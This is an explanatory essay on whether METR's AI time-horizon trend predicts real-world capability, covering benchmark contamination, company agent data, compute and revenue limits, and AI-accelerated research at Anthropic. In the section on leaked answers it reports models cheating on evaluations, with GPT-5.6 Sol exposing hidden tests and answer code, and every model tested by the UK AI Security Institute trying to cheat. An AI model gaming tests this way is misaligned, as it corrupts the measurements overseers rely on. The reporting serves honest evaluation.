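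Even the slowest line gives a date within five years, so people who trust the chart find the subject urgent. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) goes further than the table, which assumes a constant pace. She thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold for dramatic acceleration defined in its safety policy. Anthropic meets that threshold when its models improve at twice their fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. Her naive extrapolation to superintelligence within a year depends on the acceleration compounding, which would make the line on the chart curve upward.

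The table needs only a straight line, but it still relies on several assumptions:

1. The starting point is about right. An error of a factor of 2.3, the size that ErnestScribbler considered, would move the dates by about four months at the faster pace and eight at the slower one.
2. The doubling time will hold for years. The choice between 3.6 and 7 months moves the 50% date by 19 months, much more than an error in the starting point does. Money, electricity or training data could run short, and help from AI could speed things up.
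3. Human time will keep measuring difficulty at lengths that nobody has tested. To time a one-year task properly, METR would have to employ a skilled person for a year for each attempt. Long projects may also need something that short ones don't, such as learning on the job, or they may turn out to be strings of shorter tasks that models can already do.
4. The success rate in the table is high enough for the purpose. The 80% column also assumes that the 80% horizon grows as fast as the 50% one, and with Claude Opus 4.5 it didn't.
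5. Success on tasks with automatic scoring carries over to ordinary work. Naam denies this on the basis of company records, and Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, thinks the tasks too contrived to tell us much.
6. Being able to complete one-year software tasks amounts to being highly capable in the sense that matters.

The last assumption is that AI able to complete one-year software tasks would be transformative, which the trend itself can't establish. A model that could do a year of a programmer's work unaided would be very useful, and might speed up AI research a great deal. But METR's chart includes no tasks like running a hospital ward, negotiating a contract or repairing a power line. Someone could accept the May 2028 forecast for one-year software tasks and still expect transformative AI decades later, if they think most of the economy depends on abilities that software tasks don't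 test.

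## The case that benchmark trends do not show real-world capability

METR's chart could be accurate and still be poor evidence for highly capable AI if models that succeed on test tasks do much worse at ordinary work. Something similar happened with earlier language models, which by 2018 scored higher than people on a reading comprehension test but were still useless for most purposes. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* made this comparison in 2025, when METR's first study came out and many people took it to mean that AI would replace most workers within five years. The article argued that the study implied little about such AI, except that the most aggressive forecasts were probably wrong.

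### Capability, reliability and adoption

The best-known version of this view is Narayanan and Kapoor's 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, which compares AI to electricity and the internet. They distinguish capability, which is what a model can do at least some of the time, from reliability, which is how consistently it does it. Adoption is also separate, because a new tool makes little difference until people and organisations change how they work. Benchmarks mostly measure capability. GPT-4 did well on the American bar exam, for instance, but Narayanan and Kapoor thought this showed very little about whether it could practise law. The exam supplies the facts of each case, whereas a lawyer has to get them from clients, some of whom leave things out.

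Reliability matters so much because checking and correcting a model's work can take longer than doing the work without it. Suppose a clerk needs six minutes to process an invoice, so 1,000 invoices take 100 hours. A model processes them at almost no cost and gets 90% right, but nobody knows which 90%. If the clerk can check an invoice in two minutes, checking them all and redoing the 100 bad ones takes about 43 hours, less than half the original time. If checking an invoice takes the full six minutes, the clerk needs 110 hours with an equally capable model, 10 more than without it.

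OpenAI researchers have run into the same problem. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, assignments that look finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of work to correct.

Slow adoption is a weaker argument against expecting capable machines. A machine that can do most desk work is highly capable even if no company uses it. Adoption matters much more to forecasts of transformative AI, which is defined by its effects on the world. Those effects can lag behind the technology. Factories, for example, took decades to gain much from electric motors because owners had to redesign buildings and jobs around them.

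### The 50% bar and the human clock

In 2025 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis objected that METR's 50% success threshold was arbitrary and that how long a task takes people is a poor measure of how hard it is for a machine.

A model that succeeds half the time is too unreliable for many jobs, such as accounting. One reply, from the comments on *METR time horizons now 10x year*, is that "today's 50% task is tomorrow's 80% task". If the 80% horizon is always a fifth of the 50% horizon, it reaches any given length 2.3 doublings after the 50% horizon does, or only about eight months later at METR's recent pace. But this reply requires the two horizons to grow in proportion, and The Decoder's figures for Claude Opus 4.5 show that they don't always.

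A pocket calculator illustrates the objection about human time. A long column of multiplications might take a person a whole day, so a calculator would have a very long time horizon on a benchmark made only of arithmetic, even though it can do nothing else. METR's tasks are much more varied, and across them human time predicts fairly well whether a model succeeds. This supports using human time for tasks like METR's, but leaves open whether it also works for nursing, management or law.

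The horizon can also depend on very few results. *How to game the METR plot* gives the example of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose published 50% horizon was 59 minutes even though it succeeded about 60% of the time on tasks of one to two hours. The model had failed on all six samples between two and four hours, most of them from hacking contests, and these failures pulled down the logistic curve that METR fits to all of a model's results. Many people read the horizon as the length of job an AI can do, but in this case a few hacking puzzles helped to set it.

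### Tasks and testers

Witkin makes the most detailed case against METR's chart. He begins with METR's own list of ways its tasks differ from real ones. A computer can score every task, which leaves little room for value judgments. No task involves working with or against other agents, few involve a limited resource, and a single mistake rarely has serious consequences. The environment changes little unless the model changes it.

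METR broke these differences down into 16 factors and scored its tasks for messiness. On the messier half of the tasks, no model in the original study succeeded more than 30% of the time. Witkin thinks METR should have made this its main result, because the messier tasks are closer to real work. This is a fair complaint, but the figure only covers models up to early 2025. Also, if the messier tasks were longer, their length explains part of the low success rate.

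Lee describes what such tests leave out. Workplace tasks depend on other tasks and other people. Sometimes nobody is sure what needs doing, and people may disagree about whether someone did it well.

Witkin also thinks models had already seen some of the answers. Of METR's 170 original tasks, 97 came from a collection called HCAST, and METR has acknowledged that about a third of that collection has public solutions. Witkin could identify 35 of the 46 HCAST task families that METR used. Eleven of those 35 consisted of tasks with public solutions, and another ten consisted of public tasks without public solutions. A model that has memorized a solution will do better on that task without being better at new ones.

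His sharpest criticism is of the human completion times. METR recruited its testers mainly through its staff's professional contacts and ended up with about three successful timings per task, which is very few for a claim about how long humans take. It also paid by the hour, so testers could earn more by working slowly, but it added bonuses for speed. On a task that took testers two hours on average, someone paid $100 an hour would get $100 extra for succeeding and another $200 for being the fastest. Taking an extra hour would earn $100 but probably forfeit the $200, so the incentive to work slowly was weaker than hourly pay alone would suggest.

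ErnestScribbler found in a reanalysis that consistent errors in the human times would barely change the doubling time. The reanalysis couldn't test whether the tasks resemble real work, and Witkin's case is strongest on that question.

### Leaked answers and cheating

Contamination has since become a bigger problem than Witkin's examples suggest. SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems from real software projects, was for a time the standard test of AI coding. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it. Notes from the Circus' *The Automated Understudy* recounts that an audit by OpenAI had found that every leading model it tested could reproduce the original human fix or exact details of the problem statement for some tasks. OpenAI concluded that higher scores no longer reflected meaningful gains in real software development. It recommended a replacement, on which the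 best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then withdrew the recommendation because about 30% of the replacement's tasks were faulty.

Code can pass a benchmark's tests and still not be good enough for real software. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) cites METR's finding that software projects would reject many of the code changes that pass SWE-bench's tests.

Models can also cheat. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the model found ways to reveal the hidden tests and, in one case, source code containing the expected answer. Notes from the Circus gives the three horizons METR got, depending on how it treated those runs:

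| Treatment of the cheating runs | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Counted as failures | about 11 hours |
| Left out | about 71 hours |
| Counted as successes | over 270 hours |

The highest figure is 24 times the lowest, which equals more than 16 months of progress at a doubling every 3.6 months. METR said it didn't regard any of the three as a robust measurement. In July the UK's AI Security Institute reported that every model it had tested for cheating had tried to cheat.

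Cheating by models is a bigger problem for forecasters than a consistent error in the human times. If newer models find more loopholes than older ones did, and testers miss some of them, the trend line will rise too steeply.

### What agents do inside AI companies

Until September 2026, there were few numbers to inform the argument about real work. That month OpenAI published success rates for the tasks its researchers gave to agents. Its November update reported that between March and October, success rates rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

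Results varied widely by type of work. The table combines figures from OpenAI, TechRadar and *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*. Some of the narrower tasks may fall within the broad categories of communication, analysis and research infrastructure.

| Work | Success without human help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
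| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Writing code for serving models to users | 25% |

OpenAI warned that part of the improvement since March may come from changes in which tasks researchers delegate, as Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports. Such changes could raise the success rate a lot even if agents never improved. For example, if agents succeed at 70% of routine tasks and 20% of difficult ones, their overall success rate is 25% when routine tasks make up a tenth of what researchers delegate. If researchers learn what agents are good at and raise the routine share to half, the rate becomes 45%, an increase nearly as large as the one OpenAI reported.

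The bias can also work in the opposite direction. Researchers who trust their agents more may give them harder work, which would hide some of the improvement. OpenAI's September report suggests this was happening, since researchers delegated more long and high-level tasks over time.

An AI classifier judged whether the agents had succeeded, and the September figures left out cases where it was uncertain. If a fifth of all cases were uncertain and the agents had failed in all of those, a 46% success rate would fall to 37%. In the six months before that report, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. These interventions are consistent with OpenAI's claim in September that it had an automated "research intern" for tasks that take a skilled researcher a few days, because its definition of an intern allowed for human direction.

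Agents that fail half the time can still be very useful. Infobae describes an internal survey in which 27 of 28 researchers preferred working with the latest internal model to having a mid-career engineer and a model from 2024. This is strong evidence that the tools are valuable, but researchers could value them highly and still have to direct them all day.

### Minutes at Google and OpenAI

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam uses these data to estimate how long a task can be if an agent has to succeed 80% of the time. His estimate is around nine minutes at Google, which published similar data with its Gemini Argon model, and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure is 16 minutes after he raised it to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests and for faults in the agents' tools.

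He then compared these with estimates from benchmarks. Among the models METR has tested, the 80% horizon has doubled with each rise of about five points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, so a model's score on the index gives a rough estimate of its horizon. The estimates were roughly six to nine hours, 33 times as long as the real figure at OpenAI and 41 times as long at Google.

Part of this gap comes from measuring different people's time. METR measures tasks by how long they would take a newcomer to the project, and Naam notes that people who know the project could be up to ten times faster. If OpenAI's and Google's estimates reflect how long an insider would take, this difference could account for a factor of ten, leaving only a factor of three or four to explain by messier work. The insider's time still matters to companies, because an agent that does what would be a day's work for a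 newcomer may save less than an hour for the expert who would otherwise do it.

Agents complete 46% of tasks that take around three hours, yet reach 80% only on tasks that take about a quarter of an hour. The logistic curve that METR uses can fit both figures if it is flat enough, though they look hard to reconcile.

On a logarithmic scale, the middle of the two-to-four-hour band is 2.8 hours and the middle of the four-to-eight-hour band is 5.7 hours. The success rates at these two lengths determine $h$, the 50% horizon, and $\beta$, the steepness. For October, the odds of success are $0.46/0.54 = 0.85$ at 2.8 hours and $0.35/0.65 = 0.54$ at 5.7 hours. Doubling the length of a task therefore multiplies the odds by 0.63, which gives $\beta = 0.66$ and $h = 133$ minutes. The March figures give $\beta = 1.0$ and $h = 51$ minutes.

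| Time the task takes a person | Success in March | Success in October |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 91% | 90% |
| 16 minutes | 76% | 80% |
| 1 hour | 46% | 63% |
| 2.8 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 5.7 hours | 13% | 35% |
| 40 hours | 2% | 13% |

The curve reached 80% at about 13 minutes in March and about 16 minutes in October. The October figure matches Naam's, though partly by luck, since he made adjustments that this calculation leaves out. Over those seven months, the 80% horizon grew by a factor of 1.3 and the 50% horizon by a factor of 2.6. Agents improved a lot at long tasks but hardly at all at short ones, much as Claude Opus 4.5 did on METR's tests.

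The short end of the curve is somewhat doubtful. It implies that agents became slightly worse at five-minute tasks between March and October, which is hard to believe. It also depends on small differences at the long end. If October's success rate on tasks of four to eight hours had been 32% instead of 35%, the 80% horizon would be 28 minutes, and its growth since March would look substantial. Naam had data on more task lengths and for more months, so his figure is more reliable than one from a curve through two points.

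Some failures have nothing to do with task length, which may explain why success falls so slowly as tasks get longer yet is disappointing even on short ones. A researcher may leave out a file the agent needs, ask for something impossible or give it a broken tool. Suppose 15% of requests fail for such reasons, and the rest follow a curve as steep as the one in METR's original study. The 50% horizon is then about two thirds of what it would have been, and the 80% horizon is a fifth. If 20% of requests fail this way, an agent cannot reach 80% success at any length.

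This makes an 80% horizon from company data a harsh measure of the model itself, which is why Naam's adjustment matters. That horizon is a better measure of what an employer gets. Human colleagues also receive vague requests, but they usually ask what the person meant.

### Judgment

METR has begun to test abilities that a computer can't score automatically. In a study published in November 2026, it asked models to design new AI evaluations and had its own researchers judge them. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

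The trend was more encouraging. METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, while models from a year earlier were clearly below it. Faisal is harsher, writing that no model cleared the bar on judgment. The findings may not conflict, since a design can come close to an acceptable standard and still be of no use to researchers who have better ideas. But METR's rating is generous, given that nobody wanted to use the work.

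Models may improve more slowly at this kind of work because success is harder to verify. Much of the recent progress in coding and mathematics has come from reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task many times and is trained to repeat what succeeded. This works best when a computer can immediately check whether an attempt succeeded. A choice of research direction may take months to pay off, and even then people may disagree about whether it did. Matt Putz, who worked on METR's study, expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish, according to Newsroom America.

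Automatic scoring doesn't explain everything, however. METR also tested models on the NanoGPT speedrun, in which volunteers compete to train a small language model as fast as possible. The score is the training time, so success is easy to check. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that the volunteers had cut the time from about 45 minutes to less than two, and that METR estimated each further 1% reduction would take about 16 hours of human work, or $2,500. METR let six models start from a recent record and spend up to $10,000 per run. By METR's estimate, people would have cut the time by about 4% for that money. GPT-5.5 cut it by about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 by about 1.5%, while the apparent gains of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 turned out to be noise.

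The human cost is very uncertain, and none of the models were from the GPT-6 generation. Still, the test is closer to research than most benchmarks, because the contestants have to find an idea that nobody has tried. The volunteers METR interviewed said they spent most of their time on ideas that failed.

Research at OpenAI shows a similar division of labour. Infobae reports that researchers who worked on the initial training of GPT-6 Astra said people came up with all of its central ideas, although models helped carry them out. Some of the same researchers said they developed ideas for GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One said that the main idea was his own but worked well only after Codex suggested a change. The models' judgment may therefore be improving too, but the evidence for this is a few recollections.

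### Whether developers work faster

Randomised trials avoid most of the problems with benchmarks because they measure how long real work takes with and without AI. METR has run two such studies of software developers. In February 2026 it announced that selection effects from the wider use of AI had led it to redesign the more recent one.

For example, suppose half of all developers save 40% of their time with AI and the other half save nothing. The average saving is 20%. But a trial has to forbid AI on some tasks, so the developers who gain the most may refuse to take part. If they all refuse, the measured saving is zero. This bias may grow as AI becomes more useful.

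In METR's earlier trial, which used models from early 2025, experienced developers took 19% longer when they could use AI. They were working on software projects they already knew well, and afterwards they believed that AI had made them faster. *METR's Time Horizon Metric Reveals AI's Exponential Task Gains* presents this result alongside its chart of rising time horizons. Scores on test tasks were thus climbing quickly while AI was slowing down at least some skilled people.

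That is good evidence that benchmark scores and real productivity can diverge, but weak evidence about late 2026, because METR's time horizon for the best model has grown about fortyfold since then and developers have had time to learn how to use the tools. Nobody has published a clean trial with current models.

### Does the gap stay the same size?

People who trust the trends can accept most of this and reply that, with steady doubling, a gap of fixed size delays real-world capability only briefly. For Naam's 33-fold gap, the delay is about 18 months at METR's recent doubling rate and about three years at its original one. Someone who expects AI to complete one-year tasks on the benchmark in 2028 would then expect it to complete them in real work around 2030.

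This answer fails if real ability doubles more slowly. If benchmark ability doubles every $d$ months and real ability every $D$ months, a gap that starts at $k_0$ grows after $t$ months to

$$k(t) = k_0 \cdot 2^{t(1/d - 1/D)},$$

so the delay keeps getting longer, and a forecaster can't find the date by shifting the line. Naam finds this inside OpenAI, where the horizon at 80% success grew dramatically more slowly between June and October than an extension of METR's chart would predict.

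The curves fitted above allow a rough check on whether the gap widened. Suppose GPT-6 Astra's 50% horizon on METR's tasks was 40 hours in September 2026 and the frontier was doubling every 3.6 months. The benchmark horizon would then have been about 15 times OpenAI's 50% horizon of 51 minutes in March, and about 22 times OpenAI's 133 minutes in October. If the 80% benchmark horizon was a fifth of the 50% one, the ratio at 80% would have grown from about 12 to about 35.

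So the data from OpenAI show a gap that is growing, slowly at 50% success and quickly at 80%. The real 50% horizon doubled about every five months, which is faster than the seven-month pace that first made METR's chart famous. The 80% horizon doubled only about every 19 months. Continuing each line to a working year of 2,000 hours gives very different dates:

| Horizon inside OpenAI | October 2026 | If it doubles every 3.6 months | If it keeps its own pace |
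|---|---|---|---|
| 50% success | 133 minutes | September 2029 | November 2030 |
| 80% success | 16 minutes | August 2030 | 2046 |

The 2046 date depends heavily on uncertain inputs. With the 32% success rate considered earlier, the 80% horizon would double about every six months, and the date would move to about 2032. The calculation also uses seven months of data from a single company, whose researchers changed what they delegated during that time. If they gave agents harder work, the real gap is growing more slowly than the table implies, or not at all, but it is growing faster if they learned to pick tasks that suit agents.

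The evidence shows that a gap exists between benchmark scores and real-world performance much more clearly than it shows how that gap will change. This is good reason to distrust a date taken directly from METR's chart, especially for work that needs to be right most of the time. The same caution applies to METR's finding of faster progress at Anthropic, which Mother Jones describes as a result about scores on well-specified tests. But the OpenAI figures don't support the idea that progress is confined to benchmarks, because success on real tasks of four to eight hours nearly tripled in seven months.

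## Whether the trends will continue

Every date so far that came from METR's chart assumed that the doubling would continue. The fitted curve can't support that assumption by itself, because it depends only on past measurements and would be the same whether progress was about to speed up or stop. Any reason to expect the trend to continue has to come from what drove it, such as money, chips or better methods.

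### A trend that cannot last

Anthropic's run rate (its recent sales scaled up to a full year) was reportedly about $9 billion at the end of 2025. Reuters, citing one source, put it above $65 billion at the end of July 2026. That is a 7.2-fold rise in seven months, or a doubling about every two and a half months. If the run rate kept to that line, it would reach these levels:

| Date | Run rate |
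|---|---|
| End of July 2026 | $65 billion |
| End of 2026 | $270 billion |
| End of 2027 | $7.9 trillion |
| End of 2028 | $235 trillion |

World output is about $120 trillion a year, so one company's sales would pass it in around October 2028. Output, unlike sales, excludes what firms buy from one another, but even a twofold allowance for this would delay the date by only one doubling, or two and a half months. Economic growth would also make little difference. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, call growth above 10% a year extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. Even at 10%, the crossing would come less than a month later.

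The line therefore has to bend before late 2028. We can't tell when from the arithmetic, and the past growth of other companies has been a poor guide. *The tables have turned on AI sceptics* explains that software companies' growth usually spikes and then levels off within a year or two of finding a market, and that growth above 100% a year is almost unheard of for a company already earning billions. Anthropic grew by about 800% in 2025, which looked like a small competitor catching up, so a slowdown was the natural forecast for 2026. Instead, Anthropic tripled its revenue in one quarter, a pace of about 80-fold a year.

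Combined revenue can also grow at an increasing rate even if each company grows at a constant rate. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* adds up the revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini. The total grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in the part of 2026 it covers. But OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold. If one company starts at $20 billion and grows 3.5-fold every year, while another starts at $9 billion and grows tenfold, their combined revenue goes from $29 billion to $160 billion to $1,145 billion. The total grows 5.5-fold in the first year and 7.2-fold in the second because the faster-growing company makes up a growing share of it.

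### Exponential or S-curve

The simplest S-curve, the logistic, can be written as

$$L(t) = \frac{E(t)}{1 + E(t)/K},$$

where $E(t)$ is an ordinary exponential and $K$ is the ceiling. While $E$ is tiny compared with $K$, the denominator is almost 1 and the two curves coincide. When the exponential stands at a tenth of the ceiling, the S-curve is only 9% below it.

In autumn 2026, METR's chart showed a time horizon of roughly 40 hours, doubling about every 3.6 months. A pure exponential from that point can be compared with two S-curves that began on the same path, one with a ceiling of 4,000 hours (two working years) and the other with a ceiling of 400 hours (ten working weeks).

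| | No ceiling | Ceiling of 4,000 hours | Ceiling of 400 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| A year ago | 4.0 hours | 4.0 hours | 3.9 hours |
| Now | 40 hours | 40 hours | 36 hours |
| In one year | 403 hours | 366 hours | 201 hours |
| In two years | 4,060 hours | 2,020 hours | 364 hours |

METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, so current measurements could not distinguish 36 hours from 40. The pace of growth also does little to distinguish the curves. On the lowest curve, the doubling time has lengthened only from 3.6 months to 4.0, a smaller difference than the gap between METR's published estimates. Yet two years later the curves differ by a factor of 11.

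In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted an S-curve to METR's data and found that it had already passed its inflection point, after which growth slows. They offered the fit to show how fragile the exponential forecasts were, not as a forecast of their own. A logistic curve measured in hours reaches half its ceiling at the inflection point. The longest published horizon in early February 2026 was a little over six hours, so a curve past its midpoint could never have gone much above 13 hours. By September, GPT-6 Astra had exceeded that limit, completing tasks that take about a working week.

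The failure of one S-curve doesn't establish that the trend is exponential, but it does show that anyone who claims to see a ceiling in data this noisy is probably fitting the noise. Progress could also be a succession of S-curves, with one method levelling off as another takes over. OpenAI's published loss figures at least suggest this, since they barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 while longer reasoning and further training produced the gains. A forecaster who expects the succession to continue needs some reason to expect another method to take over.

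### What the trend consumes

Training compute is the input that researchers have measured best. Epoch AI estimates that the compute behind the largest training runs has grown by a factor of four to five a year since about 2020. Its 2024 report *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* estimates the largest training run that each of several constraints would allow by 2030.

| Constraint | Largest run by 2030 |
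|---|---|
| Electric power | about 2 × 10<sup>29</sup> FLOP |
| Chip production | about 9 × 10<sup>29</sup> FLOP |
| Training data | about 2 × 10<sup>30</sup> FLOP |

Electric power is the first constraint on growth in training compute. A run of 2 × 10<sup>29</sup> FLOP would be 400 times larger than Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4 in 2025. If compute keeps growing four to five times a year, developers would reach that size in about four years, in 2029. On Epoch AI's figures, then, the growth can continue for most of the decade, but not for long after it.

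The ranges behind these central estimates are wide. Epoch AI estimated that by 2030 a single site could draw 1 to 5 gigawatts, and a training run spread over several sites could draw 2 to 45 gigawatts. xAI's Colossus 2, the largest AI data centre operating in September 2026, was already close to the low end of the single-site range, drawing about 0.95 gigawatts by Epoch AI's count. Chip supply was also expanding quickly. Nvidia reported that its revenue was 106% higher in the quarter to July 2026 than a year earlier, though higher prices could account for some of the increase.

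Money may run out sooner than electricity. Tom's Hardware reported in 2026 that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned capital spending of about $725 billion for the year, up 77% from $410 billion. At that growth rate, their spending would pass $7 trillion in 2030, about a twentieth of world output and more than most investors would risk without very large returns. Even 77% growth is too slow to sustain the compute trend by itself. If a dollar continues to buy roughly 1.4 times as much compute each year, total compute will grow about 2.5-fold a year. Developers can make their largest runs grow four- or fivefold a year only by giving them a rising share of the total, which cannot exceed 100%. Higher AI revenue could relax the limit on spending, so the growth of Anthropic's sales matters to a forecast of capability.

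Data is harder to assess because models now learn from more than existing text. Epoch AI has estimated that developers would use up the stock of public human writing between 2026 and 2032. *Thoughts by a non-economist on AI and economics* (Windows on Theory, 2025), by the computer scientist Boaz Barak, compares models so far to students who learn from textbooks, whereas scientists and inventors have to discover things that nobody has written down. If models can improve only by running laboratory experiments or acting in the world, they will learn only as fast as those experiments allow. Barak saw no sign of such a slowdown yet in late 2025, when METR's trend line was getting steeper. But much of the recent improvement came from programming and mathematics, where a computer can generate practice problems and check the answers without real-world experiments.

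Algorithmic efficiency is the remaining input. Epoch AI estimates that better methods cut the compute needed for a given result by about two-thirds each year. These gains might not sustain the trend alone if chips or money ran short, because researchers find better methods by running experiments, which use compute.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025), co-authored by a METR researcher, estimates how much a slowdown in compute growth would slow the growth of autonomous capability. It assumes that spending on compute also drives algorithmic progress. Because compute and time horizons both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, it derives that the horizon's growth must be proportional to the growth of compute. If compute doubled half as often, the horizon would too. Its doubling time would rise from 3.6 months to 7.2, and the forecast date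 for a working-year horizon at 50% success would move from May 2028 to early 2030. Using OpenAI's projection of its own compute, the paper finds that a one-month horizon at 80% success could arrive seven years later than a straight-line extrapolation suggests.

The conclusion depends almost entirely on this assumption, which rules out AI systems finding better algorithms without a matching increase in compute. People who expect an acceleration think that is what is happening.

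### Gains that are cheap only once

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, has a different reason to expect slowing, even with plenty of compute. In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), he argues that developers have been using up an easy, one-time gain from reinforcement learning (RL), or training by trial and error.

Ord started from charts that OpenAI published for o1, its first reasoning model. Raising the model's score on a mathematics contest from about 20% to about 80% took either roughly 100 times as much thinking at run time or roughly 10,000 times as much RL training. On this evidence, multiplying RL compute by some factor gives the same gain as multiplying thinking time by that factor's square root, so ten times the RL compute matches only about three times the thinking time.

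That was still worthwhile while RL was a tiny part of the training budget. Suppose a developer uses 100 units of compute for initial training and 1 for RL, then increases the RL compute tenfold at each step.

| RL compute | Total training compute | Increase in total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 101 | |
| 10 | 110 | 9% |
| 100 | 200 | 82% |
| 1,000 | 1,100 | 450% |

Each step brings about the same gain, but the first adds almost no compute, while the third adds four and a half times the previous total. Ord noted that xAI had already used about as much compute for RL as for initial training on Grok 4, which put it at the third row of the table in 2025.

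Longer run times have a similar drawback, but the expense comes when the model is used. A model that thinks 100 times longer can solve harder problems, but the user pays for 100 times as much computation on every problem. A company can raise thinking time from seconds to hours only once, and customers may not pay for months of it. *METR Time Horizons* uses the budget argument to predict that the fast trend in time horizons will slow in 2026 or 2027, once RL takes a sizable share of spending on compute. Ord wrote in 2026 that he expected "appreciable slowing in 2027+".

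By November 2026 the slowing hadn't appeared on METR's chart, where the horizon was still doubling about every 3.6 months. Ord could reasonably answer that he had not predicted it for 2026. His conversion rate between training and thinking also comes from one company's charts of one early model on one kind of exam, and a better RL method would change it. But the logic of the table doesn't depend on that rate, because a cost that has grown from 1% of a budget to half of it can't grow by the same factor again within that budget. A large improvement in methods could make up for this, but the question is where it would come from.

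### AI that speeds up AI research

AI R&D acceleration is the speed-up in AI progress that comes from using AI to do AI research. It is the main reason to think the trend could continue despite slower growth in its inputs, or even steepen.

The companies have made the case for it largely from their own records. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. How much this speeds up research depends on how much of the work is coding. In an analysis published by METR (2026), its researcher Thomas Kwa uses a standard formula from economics. If researchers used to spend a fraction $\beta$ of their time on code, and code output rises by a factor $M$, their total output rises by a factor $M^\beta$. With half their time on code and eight times the code, that gives $8^{0.5} = 2.83$. Kwa gets 2.33 to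 2.66 under a version of the formula in which AI speeds up unimportant code more than important code.

He also lists reasons why new code may be worth less than old code, such as verbosity. If AI writes twice as many lines to do the same job, the real increase is fourfold, and the formula gives a speed-up of 2. Researchers also have to wait for experiments to finish, and writing more code doesn't give them more chips. If progress depended equally on researchers and on compute for experiments, and compute stayed the same, a researcher speed-up of 2.83 would make overall progress only about 1.7 times as fast. Kwa's colleagues at METR disagreed with one another over these estimates.

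Narayanan, who co-wrote the "normal technology" essay, expects even less. On Substack, he warned against mistaking the delegation of tasks for faster progress. He noted that many software teams already had AI write nearly all their code but shipped only moderately faster, with unclear benefits for users. He thinks AI will take over whatever people understand well enough to specify as a task, while people keep the work between the tasks, which is essential but hard to write down. He also points to a puzzle in science, where individual researchers have become more productive while collective progress has slowed by most measures.

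These arguments concern what ought to happen. METR's study at Anthropic tried to measure what did.

### What METR found at Anthropic

METR's staff worked on the study from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They had staff survey results, data on training compute, algorithmic efficiency and headcount, and internal benchmark scores, including those of unreleased models. They also interviewed about 15 key staff members. The study's central measurement was the 1.9-fold speed-up on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR's overall judgment, which thezvi quotes, was "around twice", based on everything it saw, but METR wouldn't have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3.

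METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. According to CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*, METR attributed perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI, again warning that this was uncertain. If the pace is 1.9 times the earlier one, 80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, so the pace without AI's help would have been about 1.2 times the earlier one. METR also thought that other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

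Anthropic's staff told METR that AI mostly helped as an assistant, and METR judged it not yet capable of highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important stages of training. But The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that users of the most capable internal model estimated they were about 12 times as productive as without AI, twice what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR treated these informal polls as very weak evidence. In its review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) had already asked for larger samples and finer answer options in such surveys, and noted that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one.

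Outsiders can check very little of this. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR could disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, which they did. It acknowledged that readers therefore have to trust its judgment more than is ideal. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted this drawback in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster.

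METR had access and received no payment from Anthropic for the work, which gives its judgment some weight. Its conclusions were also less favorable to the company than Anthropic's own account. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's view that the August public risk report "overall understates" the acceleration then under way. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought the models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Still, much of the non-public evidence could plausibly be read in several ways, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to combine it.

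### Other explanations for the same curve

The public part of the evidence is a chart with a few dozen points at most, and other stories fit it.

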